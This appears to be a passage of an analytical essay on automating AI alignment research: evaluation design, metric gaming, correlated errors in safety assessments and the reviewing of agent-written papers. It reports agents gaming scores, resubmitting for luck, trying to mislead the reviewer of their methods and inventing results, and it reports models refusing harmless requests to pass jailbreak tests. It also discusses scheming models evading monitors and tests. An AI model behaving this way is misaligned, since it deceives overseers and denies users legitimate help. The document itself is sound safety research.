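The TASTE scores show no clear improvement over time. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored higher than Opus 5, a much stronger model released nine months later. Haiku's score drops to 40% without the four most repeated proposals, so some of its lead was luck. The margins of error are wide enough that models could have improved by several points over the period undetected. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 600 independent pairs.

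Longer reasoning gives a more encouraging result for one model. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. A gain of 12 points is only about 11 more correct answers out of 92, and both tests use the same proposals, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Longer reasoning also helped models less when they gave their own opinions, so some of the benefit may come from working out what a given researcher likes.

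Jan Leike has argued that models are getting better at fuzzy tasks as well as crisp ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some supporting data, though it comes from the company's own staff and models and covers AI research generally. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer is not sure what a good answer looks like, rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026, as judged by a Claude model.

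The same essay describes a test that comes closer to research judgment. Anthropic looked through sessions in which its researchers were investigating an open question with Claude, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

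Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison between models and people is unfair, because it deliberately chose moments when the person had made a poor choice. A model could win simply by avoiding one known mistake. The improvement between models is more informative, since they all faced the same moments, though the judge may favour the kind of suggestion Claude models make. Choosing the next step in an investigation already under way is also much easier than deciding which investigation to start, because a bad step usually becomes apparent within hours.

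Anthropic suspects that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. But almost anyone can tell whether an explanation of a joke is right, so developers had reliable feedback as they improved their models. Experienced people judging research proposals initially agree 53% of the time, which weakens the comparison.

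The company also argues that much of the work may not need great taste, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That describes capabilities research better than alignment research. A broken training run is obvious, but a model that has learned to conceal something may look fine until somebody thinks to ask the right question. The argument is stronger for known faults, as the August experiment showed.

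### Who directs research inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of how much AI now directs their work. These measures are self-reported and cover AI research as a whole, of which safety is a small part.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced by stage of research, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the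 total.

That share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. An agent might write ten thousand lines of code to carry out a decision that takes one sentence to state, so planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all the planning. How often people had to step in is a better measure. Over the previous six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

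Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would also identify the problem itself, and Anthropic found no measured area where that happens. So a person still chose the problem in the 26% of work that Claude led.

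The rise may also look fast partly because of how the scale works. More than 90% of the work is now at level 3 or above, where AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. If many tasks were just below level 4, a modest improvement in the models could move many of them up at once.

Anthropic's method could also introduce errors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Internal records probably capture code and experiments better than they capture a conversation where two people decide to drop a project.

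METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR later studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Yet researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. So AI can speed up research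 substantially while people still choose its direction. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

An internal Anthropic study from October gives a rough idea of how much agents depend on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This fits the idea that human attention is now scarce, but the waiting includes routine approvals as well as decisions about what to study. Idle agents also cost very little, so someone who keeps five sessions open and answers them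 in turn could produce a similar waiting time without being short of ideas.

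## Designing the measures that agents optimise

Once someone has chosen a problem, agents still need a measure to optimise. Wen and colleagues argue that the main limit on alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This means finding metrics, data and models on which agents can keep improving without overfitting (getting better at the test but not at the task).

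The researchers' experience with their own testbeds supports their view. They built three, for chat preferences, mathematics and code. They knew the problem well and worked hard to remove shortcuts from each testbed, but on mathematics and code the agents still found ways to score well that used neither the weak teacher nor the strong student's own abilities. The researchers therefore let the agents optimise only on chat.

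### From a worry about deception to a number

Deception, one of the ten faults in the August study, shows how many decisions go into a target. The word is broad, so Chen and colleagues narrowed it to a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false, and every later step depends on this definition. They left out models that lie because their instructions tell them to, which they regard as a different mechanism that might need a different repair.

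Next they chose MASK, a public honesty benchmark that compares what a model claims under pressure with what it claims when asked plainly. For example, a small model may answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but when a user asks it to continue a document that says the capital is Sydney, it may write as if that were true. This counts as deception because the model contradicts its own stated belief. If the model believed the capital was Sydney, it would be wrong but honest.

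The three scored tests for deception are all parts of MASK and cover known facts, continuations and disinformation. For privacy, the researchers used three separate benchmarks. Their admission rule allowed both approaches because a test only had to differ from the others in one respect, such as its subject or its scorer.

Someone also has to decide how software recognises the fault. Across the study, some scorers apply a fixed rule, some use a language model to grade free text, and some grade the transcript of a whole exchange. Any of these can leave a loophole. One human researcher who proposed a repair for deception noticed that a model could look safer by ceasing to express beliefs, while becoming less honest. The researcher therefore proposed training only on answers that commit to a claim, and checking that hedging did not increase.

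The untrained model's baseline score has to be precise enough to detect a real gain. Chen and colleagues therefore required at least 25 separately graded items per benchmark and used about 200 on average. For a model that gets half the items right, the margin of error is about ±7 points with 200 items and about ±20 points with 25. Agents trying 150 methods on a 25-item test would mostly be responding to chance differences in scores.

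The researchers required the held-out test to probe the same mechanism as the scored tests, because failing on a different mechanism would not show that the repair was superficial. The test also had to use a different domain or new scenarios, so that a method could not pass by learning the style of the scored tests. For deception, they chose DeceptionBench, a separate dataset that gives models different incentives to deceive. The held-out tests for power seeking and privacy are weaker, because each uses a different portion of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising.

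The last part, the capability check, uses 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. The researchers let models show their working on the mathematics problems, because small models forced to give only a final answer did so badly that the check could not have detected any damage. They also decided how large a drop in capability to tolerate, which is why the winning deception method passed despite getting worse at following instructions.

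Chen and colleagues then briefed the agents with the definition, the names of the scored benchmarks, the model's current score on each and a one-line hint about what would raise it, but no test items. They named the benchmarks on purpose, since human researchers also know which tests they are trying to improve scores on.

Chen and colleagues made some of these choices and took others from earlier work, but no agent made any of them. MASK already separated lying from being wrong, which was probably the hardest step. Chen and colleagues still had to select and check the benchmarks. At 50 items per benchmark and three to five scored benchmarks per fault, they would have read 1,500 to 2,500 items, perhaps a week's work. The study shows what agents can do once a concern has been turned into a set of good tests, but it gives little idea of how long it takes to create such tests when nobody has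 done so before.

### What happens when the measure is weak

To find out how much the choice of tests mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where the model ended up worse than before training.

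The researchers repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers ran each team's winning method on tests the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, which an agent could not have known from its own score alone.

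The easiest way to score well on a jailbreak test without serving its purpose is to refuse everything. The researchers checked for this separately, and the methods that failed the check scored far better on the target. On one benchmark they closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for the methods that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Anthropic has made the same point about safety testing in general. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of conversations about suicide, where a model that declines every question does well on a refusal test but fails a person in crisis.

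Repairing ten faults at once required a new formula. In the larger experiments on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, most of the ten scores started close to the safe end, so it was easy for one of them not to move, and under a plain geometric mean that would have reduced the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues used this instead:

score = (k / 10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

Here k is the number of faults that improved, and each c is the share of the gap closed on one of them. Closing 80% of the gap on one fault and none on the other nine gives a score of 8%, while closing 20% on all ten gives 20%.

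They also had to anticipate ways a model could score well without becoming safer. The judge rates babble as harmless because it contains nothing objectionable, so they added a check for coherence. A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test, so they checked for that too. Other checks covered whether the model refused harmless requests and whether any one fault became significantly worse.

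The refusal check determined which attempt won. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt earned 48.0 but failed this check, while the best attempt to pass every check earned 21.6. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 failed on refusals. The winner passed with no margin, and the winner on the larger model passed the same limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When agents search this hard, the best accepted method is likely to be very close to whatever limit people set, so a slightly stricter limit would have produced a different winner and a lower score.

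Even a decent set of tests may stop being informative partway through a search. Chen and colleagues took four deception methods from different points in the ranking and ran each through 100 audits, in which a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one around the middle 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. The top-ranked method was not detectably safer than the mid-ranked one. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the top-ranked method.

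The researchers offer several explanations. The agents may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have been unable to get much safer, or gains may have continued too slowly to be visible across four methods. If the benchmarks were the cause, this is fairly direct evidence for the bottleneck claim, because another good test would have helped these agents more than another day of searching.

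### How often agents game the score

None of the April researchers predicted how their agents would game the score. Agents exploited patterns in the data that gave away likely answers, exploited random variation between runs, and used the scoring system to learn about hidden answers. When the researchers patched a loophole, agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, which is too few to be practical.

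The usual safeguard, testing on data that differs from the training data, did not catch all of this. When Wen and colleagues did so for mathematics and code, methods that relied on patterns in the training data still did well. For code, the training and test problems came from the same collection and differed only in difficulty, so they probably shared the same patterns. They now recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

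By August the design was tighter. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and received only overall scores. Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both studies, so people seem to have learned to build a better measure by watching agents break an earlier one.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approves methods. Some cases fall into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

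Resubmission is fairly mild, and many human researchers have rerun an experiment with a new random seed and kept the better result. Excluding resubmissions leaves 13 to 18 methods, or about 1%. But all these figures count only what the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The rate may also be low because these agents could raise their scores honestly, by finding better methods. Cheating is more tempting when a task cannot be done honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite a figure of 45% for how often Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks. Agents may therefore game a measure at a much higher rate than 2.4% when no legitimate method can improve their score, and designers won't always know in advance that this is the case.

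### Formalisation as the scarce skill

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is strategic judgment and formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise, answerable question. He expects AI to automate a task sooner if its output is easy to verify, its specification is clear, feedback is quick, training data is plentiful and it draws on few fields at once. Running a standard evaluation does well on all these criteria, but deciding what it should measure does badly on most.

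His example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect its own aims. The task is to define it precisely enough to write a test, and to be confident that the test measures the right thing. The August deception score falls far short of this. It measures how often a small model contradicts its own stated beliefs under a few kinds of pressure, which a deceptively aligned model might never do. Because the two concerns have nearly the same name, it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on the other.

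Africa reports that his team states in three of its five research agendas that it has not found the right precise questions. He uses AI to brainstorm, and it can suggest twenty formalisations for a person to judge. He expects this to help by roughly a factor of two, and expects no sudden jump in the 18 months from March 2026.

This is an informed opinion, but Africa himself calls the quantitative evidence thin and asks readers for benchmarks of formalisation ability. His team also specialises in this kind of work, and specialists tend to think their own skill is scarce. He acknowledges that he could be wrong in at least two ways. Someone might find a quick way to derive testable predictions from a formalisation, which would give agents the feedback they lack. Or taste may be a product of reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly as models get better at reasoning.

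Still, the argument fits the experiments. Agents did well on ten faults that other people had already formalised, but produced nothing useful for safety when the formalisation was poor. Cotton-Barratt raises the further possibility that people are better at reasoning about which training would make a system aligned than at measuring whether the training worked. If so, optimising the best available measure could leave a model worse aligned than training it according to their best guess.

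### Failures that have no benchmark

Agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has written a test. Chen and colleagues point to two kinds of failure that lack tests, those that are new in the most capable models and those that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Their study was limited to widely studied failures, so it could not include either kind.

Rare failures are hard to measure even when people know what to look for. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 conversations, and an agent comparing methods would need many times that for each attempt. Chen and colleagues want better ways to estimate such small probabilities, so that agents have a measure to optimise before the failure shows up.

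Other problems are hard to measure for a different reason. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Even a carefully designed test on today's models can't settle that. The post still argues for building many more benchmarks of safety research, partly because automating the measurable problems would free people to work on threat models and new metrics.

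### Agents as authors of measures

Agents can also help write the tests, and to some extent they already do. In the August audits, a person writes a short instruction describing the fault and a rubric for scoring it, and a model invents the scenarios, plays the user and grades the result. One audit can rate ten faults from the same set of conversations. Rating them with benchmarks would take 30 to 50 runs per attempt. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would take a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure and generate a realistic test for it. They also suggest training a model on examples from earlier generations of models to predict which failures the next generation will have.

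In both the audits and the proposed test generator, the fault still comes from a person or an incident. Supplying a fault takes much less work than writing hundreds of test cases by hand, so agents could ease much of the bottleneck even with no talent for formalisation. Someone would still have to decide whether the generated test measures the right thing.

Bowkis and colleagues see a danger in handing that decision to agents as well. At present, people define the metrics and agents optimise them. Once agents do both, a flaw in an agent's metric affects all the later research that optimises it. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten instead depend on one metric with a 10% chance of being badly flawed, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 10%.

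This is equally true of metrics that people write, and researchers have used performance gap recovered in many studies. Bowkis and colleagues think agents' metrics will be worse because their flaws will be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody seems to have directly compared the flaws in agent-written and human-written metrics, and such a comparison would be useful before agents write most of them.

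### Whether good measures need inside access

Outsiders can do much of this work. Chen and colleagues credit the existing benchmarks and auditing tools to researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, and their own code and benchmarks are public. The main obstacle for an outside group may be money. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, a Princeton-led collaboration by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that testing several agents on a single benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars. It also finds that good metrics are harder to design for agents, because agents work in changing settings and increasingly alongside other agents.

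Outsiders also need agents strong enough to expose a bad measure. The April researchers discovered the loopholes only when they ran a capable agent on the testbeds. Anyone with ordinary paid access to a strong model can do the same. But if developers use a more capable unreleased model for their own research, it may find loopholes that the public model missed.

Insiders have the clearest advantage in noticing new failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often writes an evaluation after identifying a failure in one of its models. Its tests for GPT-6.2 cover agents that get around explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during training and observes models in use. Outsiders see none of the training data and only a small part of how the models are used, and they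 usually discover a new failure after the developer does, if at all.

That advantage would shrink if developers published examples. Someone who has read five transcripts of a strange new behaviour can start working out what it is and how to test for it, without access to the model's weights or any say in its training. The proposed system for turning transcripts into tests would also need only the transcripts. Predicting failures before they appear would require much more, because the forecaster learns from the training set-ups and early versions of past models, which developers mostly keep private.

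Insiders are also better placed to check a measure against real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to its expectations. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still good for comparing models, but it did not accurately predict how often they would misbehave. An outside group could have written the same test, but would have needed OpenAI's production data to discover the discrepancy.

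## Checking results and finding the flawed ones

A metric can rank 150 methods, but someone still has to decide whether a study's conclusion follows from its data and what many studies together imply about a particular model. Agents produce results much faster than people can read them, so checking could easily become the next bottleneck. It would be worse if people did check the work and approved it even though it was wrong.

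### Misleading assessments without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this worse possibility while assuming that the agents are not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In their scenario, the agents do the job they were given, but the developer still becomes confident in a dangerous model.

The proposed research programme runs in generations. Agents of one generation work with people to align the next, and the work ends in an overall safety assessment, defined as an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. The assessment could be a risk report, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) or one person's considered judgment. If the estimate is reassuring, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor, so errors can carry forward. If each of ten successive assessments had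 an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 40%.

A single study's conclusion can be false, for instance because its author misjudged how much a test on a small model shows about a large one. Even if every study is right within its stated uncertainty, whoever combines them can still draw the wrong conclusion.

Human researchers make both kinds of error, and in most sciences later work corrects them. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment cannot rely on later correction, because an over-optimistic assessment may be discovered only after the developer has deployed the model.

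With ordinary faults, milder failures would probably show up before serious ones. Today's models often state their intentions in their reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. The case for expecting early warnings of scheming is much weaker, because a model that schemes has a reason to avoid producing them.

They give five reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than human ones:

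- Training on human approval leaves the errors that judges tend to miss.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.
- Agents produce a lot of research, so an assessment may rest on far more studies, with more hidden connections between them.
- Aligning a superhuman model may require arguments that no person can follow.

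Some invented numbers illustrate the argument about training. Suppose 100 papers are flawed. Half have an obvious flaw, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half have a subtle flaw, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 50 of the 100. Now suppose training removes flaws at the same rates, 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves 5 papers with obvious flaws and 45 with subtle ones. If reviewers' catch rates stay the same, they catch only 9 of these 50.

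Review now catches 18% of flawed papers, down from 50%, but the number that get through has also fallen, from 50 to 41. So a low rate of detected errors would be weak reassurance, but it doesn't follow that agents' research would contain more undetected errors in total, unless agents also write many more papers, which they probably will.

Some evidence already suggests that agents' work is correlated. In the April and August experiments, agents that were free to choose their own methods converged on a few kinds. This doesn't show that they make the same mistakes, but agents that choose similar methods will probably also overlook the same things. Arguments that nobody can follow are still a prediction. Wen and colleagues report that they could understand everything their agents proposed, though they expect that to change if developers reward only outcomes.

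### Ten studies and one shared assumption

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model schemes. Agents run ten studies. Each has an 80% chance of reporting "safe" if the model does not scheme and a 40% chance if it does. All ten report "safe".

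If the studies are independent, each report halves the odds that the model schemes:

odds of scheming = (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ = 1/1024

That is a probability of about 0.1%, and the developer might well deploy the model.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, such as that the model cannot tell when someone is testing it, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each study reports "safe" with probability 0.8 whether the model schemes or not, so the reports carry no information. The odds become:

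odds of scheming = 0.8 × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201

The probability is about 17%. The evidence is the same, and no individual study contains a mistake, but the risk is more than 150 times as high.

Adding more studies of the same kind hardly helps:

| Studies reporting "safe" | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
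| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

After about five studies, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption they share. An eleventh study that also relied on it would leave the risk at 17%, while an equally informative study that did not would lower the risk to about 9%.

The example is more extreme than real cases, where a false assumption usually weakens studies without making them worthless and may leave traces, such as results that don't fit together. But the example also makes the developer's task easier, because the developer knows that there is one shared assumption and how likely it is to be false. Bowkis and colleagues, by contrast, describe ten papers that all assume a particular theory of how models come to behave as they do, when nobody has noticed that the papers share this assumption.

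Shared assumptions can come from the agents, their reviewers, or methods used across the field. The dependencies between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible fails at once. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed drawing these dependencies as a network of probabilities (a Bayesian belief network), and Bowkis and colleagues think this may help. The network makes explicit how results are combined, but it only includes the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

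An assessment based on a few decisive studies would have fewer connections to get wrong. But if an agent picks those studies from a large collection, the assessment depends on the agent's judgment of which ones are important.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well current agents do research when there is no score to raise. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 in API credits and GPU time, and asked it for a paper of conference quality. The original authors, who had already spent months on the question, then reviewed the result.

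One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. It came from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other question was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when changes in new data make the predictions worse, but not when the changes are harmless.

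The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

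The alarm agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It then concluded that an alarm using the model's internal workings could not beat one that ignored them. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail. The agent also proposed its own alarm, which beat two published methods on artificially altered data. On data that had changed naturally, the alarm's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

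The personality paper had similar problems. The traits looked hand-picked, the training set was small and poorly justified, and one measure may have been circular. The reviewer, David Demitri Africa, thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results.

Reviewers other than the original authors could also find these flaws. Each agent could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished paper. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained most of the experts' main criticisms. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that every statistic would fail.

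The agents were poor at judging how serious criticisms were. The reviews listed fatal flaws next to many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, but never started again with a better design. When one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. The subagent was also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

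Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive as the AI reviewers. The reviews therefore don't show that AI can already find the flaws and that people only need to rank them. Running the same tools on the original authors' own papers would be a simple first check.

Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Africa had already argued that strategic judgment is the main bottleneck, and the team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software produced many of the same failures, though that agent tested its ideas on naturally changed data. The reviews were so emphatic that bias probably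 doesn't explain the verdicts, but a newer model might do better.

Given Bowkis and colleagues' argument, these results are reassuring only in the short term. The papers were visibly flawed, and the agents reported their negative results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that using a reliable AI reviewer as a training signal could bring quick progress. If the reviewer were only fairly reliable, the same training would remove the flaws it detects and leave the ones it misses.

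### How much there is to read

In the August study, agents wrote a short paper on each of 1,601 methods. An expert who spent half an hour on each paper would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read them all. For a single fault, five agents produced roughly 150 methods in at most two days, and one person would need nearly two working weeks to read the papers on them. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that reading would cost about $11,000, while the agents' inference cost less than $1,000.

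The half-hour figure is an assumption, and it covers only reading a paper, not verifying it. Kirgis and colleagues found that grading in depth took experts days, which is partly why they studied only two papers. At two days per paper, one person would need about 13 years of work to grade 1,601 papers.

Nobody has to read every paper when there is a trustworthy score. The leaderboard and the held-out test identify the winners, and ten winning papers take five hours to read. The reading load is a much bigger problem for research like the personality study, where an expert has to judge which papers are good.

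Wen and colleagues give the most direct reason to think checking will remain manageable. They say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they did not measure that time, and understanding a method is only part of deciding whether to believe its score. After the agents unexpectedly gamed their scores, Anthropic concluded that people need to inspect agents' methods as well as their results.

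Checking may also get harder as a search goes on. A model rated the August methods for complexity, and its ratings rose over time for every fault. The winning methods tend to come late, so they are probably harder to read than the average method. In April, complexity rose at first and then levelled off while scores kept improving. The agents had usually tested which components of a method made a difference and dropped the rest, which leaves a reviewer with less to read.

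Chen and colleagues built safeguards that reduce the work of checking results. The paper for each method covers the motivation, earlier work, training objective, data and settings. The system freezes this paper before training begins, so the agent cannot invent a justification after seeing the score. Besides the monitor that looks for forbidden shortcuts, a second monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper omits something a reader would need to repeat the run. If the agent edits the code afterwards, it needs approval again.

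These checks let a person trust the paper's description of what the agent did, which removes some of the most tedious reviewing work. They don't establish that the experiment was worth doing or that the conclusion follows. In the rerun of the alarm question, GPT-5.6 Sol also recorded its hypotheses in advance, but its experiments were still too small to support a conclusion.

The monitors also run on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so a monitor may share the blind spot that led an agent to make a mistake. Using a monitor model from another developer would probably reduce this risk, although developers train their models on much of the same text.

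### Judging the process that produced the work

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output by examining it and evaluating the process that produced it. Using the second approach could reduce how much people have to read much further. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can try to follow the physics, or can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation combines the two. A manager's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee hid on purpose, and it would still be good enough if the manager had other reasons to trust the employee.

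A scientist reading a colleague's paper can normally assume that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. That assumption is less safe with an agent, which may have learned in training to produce whatever its judges approve of. Checks that are adequate for a human's paper may therefore be inadequate for an agent's, even if the two papers look equally good.

Studying how an agent's behaviour generalises can provide evidence about its process. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can mark only the first two. They can train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, that is some reason to trust it on level three. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do would provide stronger evidence, and even a tool that could only rule out some forms of deception would help. A scheming model could distort the behavioural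 evidence, and perhaps the tools' readings too.

Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, for a reason that applies even without scheming. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill carried over to designing experiments, people would have to judge the agent's designs, which they could not do reliably in the first place.

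An agent's logs are a more ordinary source of evidence about how it worked. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of their runs and found no significant attempts to cheat, but they did find five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five before the final draft. These findings are useful, but nine people worked on the log analysis, with help from AI, and it covered only a handful of runs.

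Judging a process saves a lot of reading because one judgment covers everything the process produces. But all of those results then depend on that judgment, like the shared assumption in the ten-study example. If a developer accepts 1,601 papers because the agents behind them seem trustworthy, and is wrong about the agents, all the papers become doubtful.

### Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones

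Researchers have also proposed methods of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. In one approach, AI systems break a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. In another, two AI systems debate whether a piece of work is sound, and a person judges the debate, ideally by examining the single point that decides it. Developers can also devote a lot of resources to a few very careful evaluations and train a model to imitate them.

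Carlsmith doubts that this works at every level of difficulty. A large team of ordinary online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into many pieces and AI systems debated each one. But he points out that automated alignment research doesn't have to begin at a superhuman level. An agent as good as the best human researchers would be extremely useful, and its work should be much easier to evaluate.

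Bowkis and colleagues identify two further problems for overall safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions still call for judgment. For example, experts may disagree about whether an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is strong evidence about a new large one. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

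The answers also have to be combined. This is simple in a debate about a logical argument, because the conclusion fails if one step fails, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Suppose a developer gives each of the ten studies in the earlier example to a different reviewer. Every reviewer correctly reports that the study is sound on its own terms, and a procedure that treats the ten reports as independent returns 0.1%. That figure doesn't account for an assumption that all ten studies relied on, because nobody was assigned to check for one.

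Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people have far less to read. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could predict the conclusions of the original research after reading only those studies. However, if the original research rests on a false assumption, an agent could still predict its conclusions very well from new studies that share the assumption, so a high score would not show that the conclusions were true.

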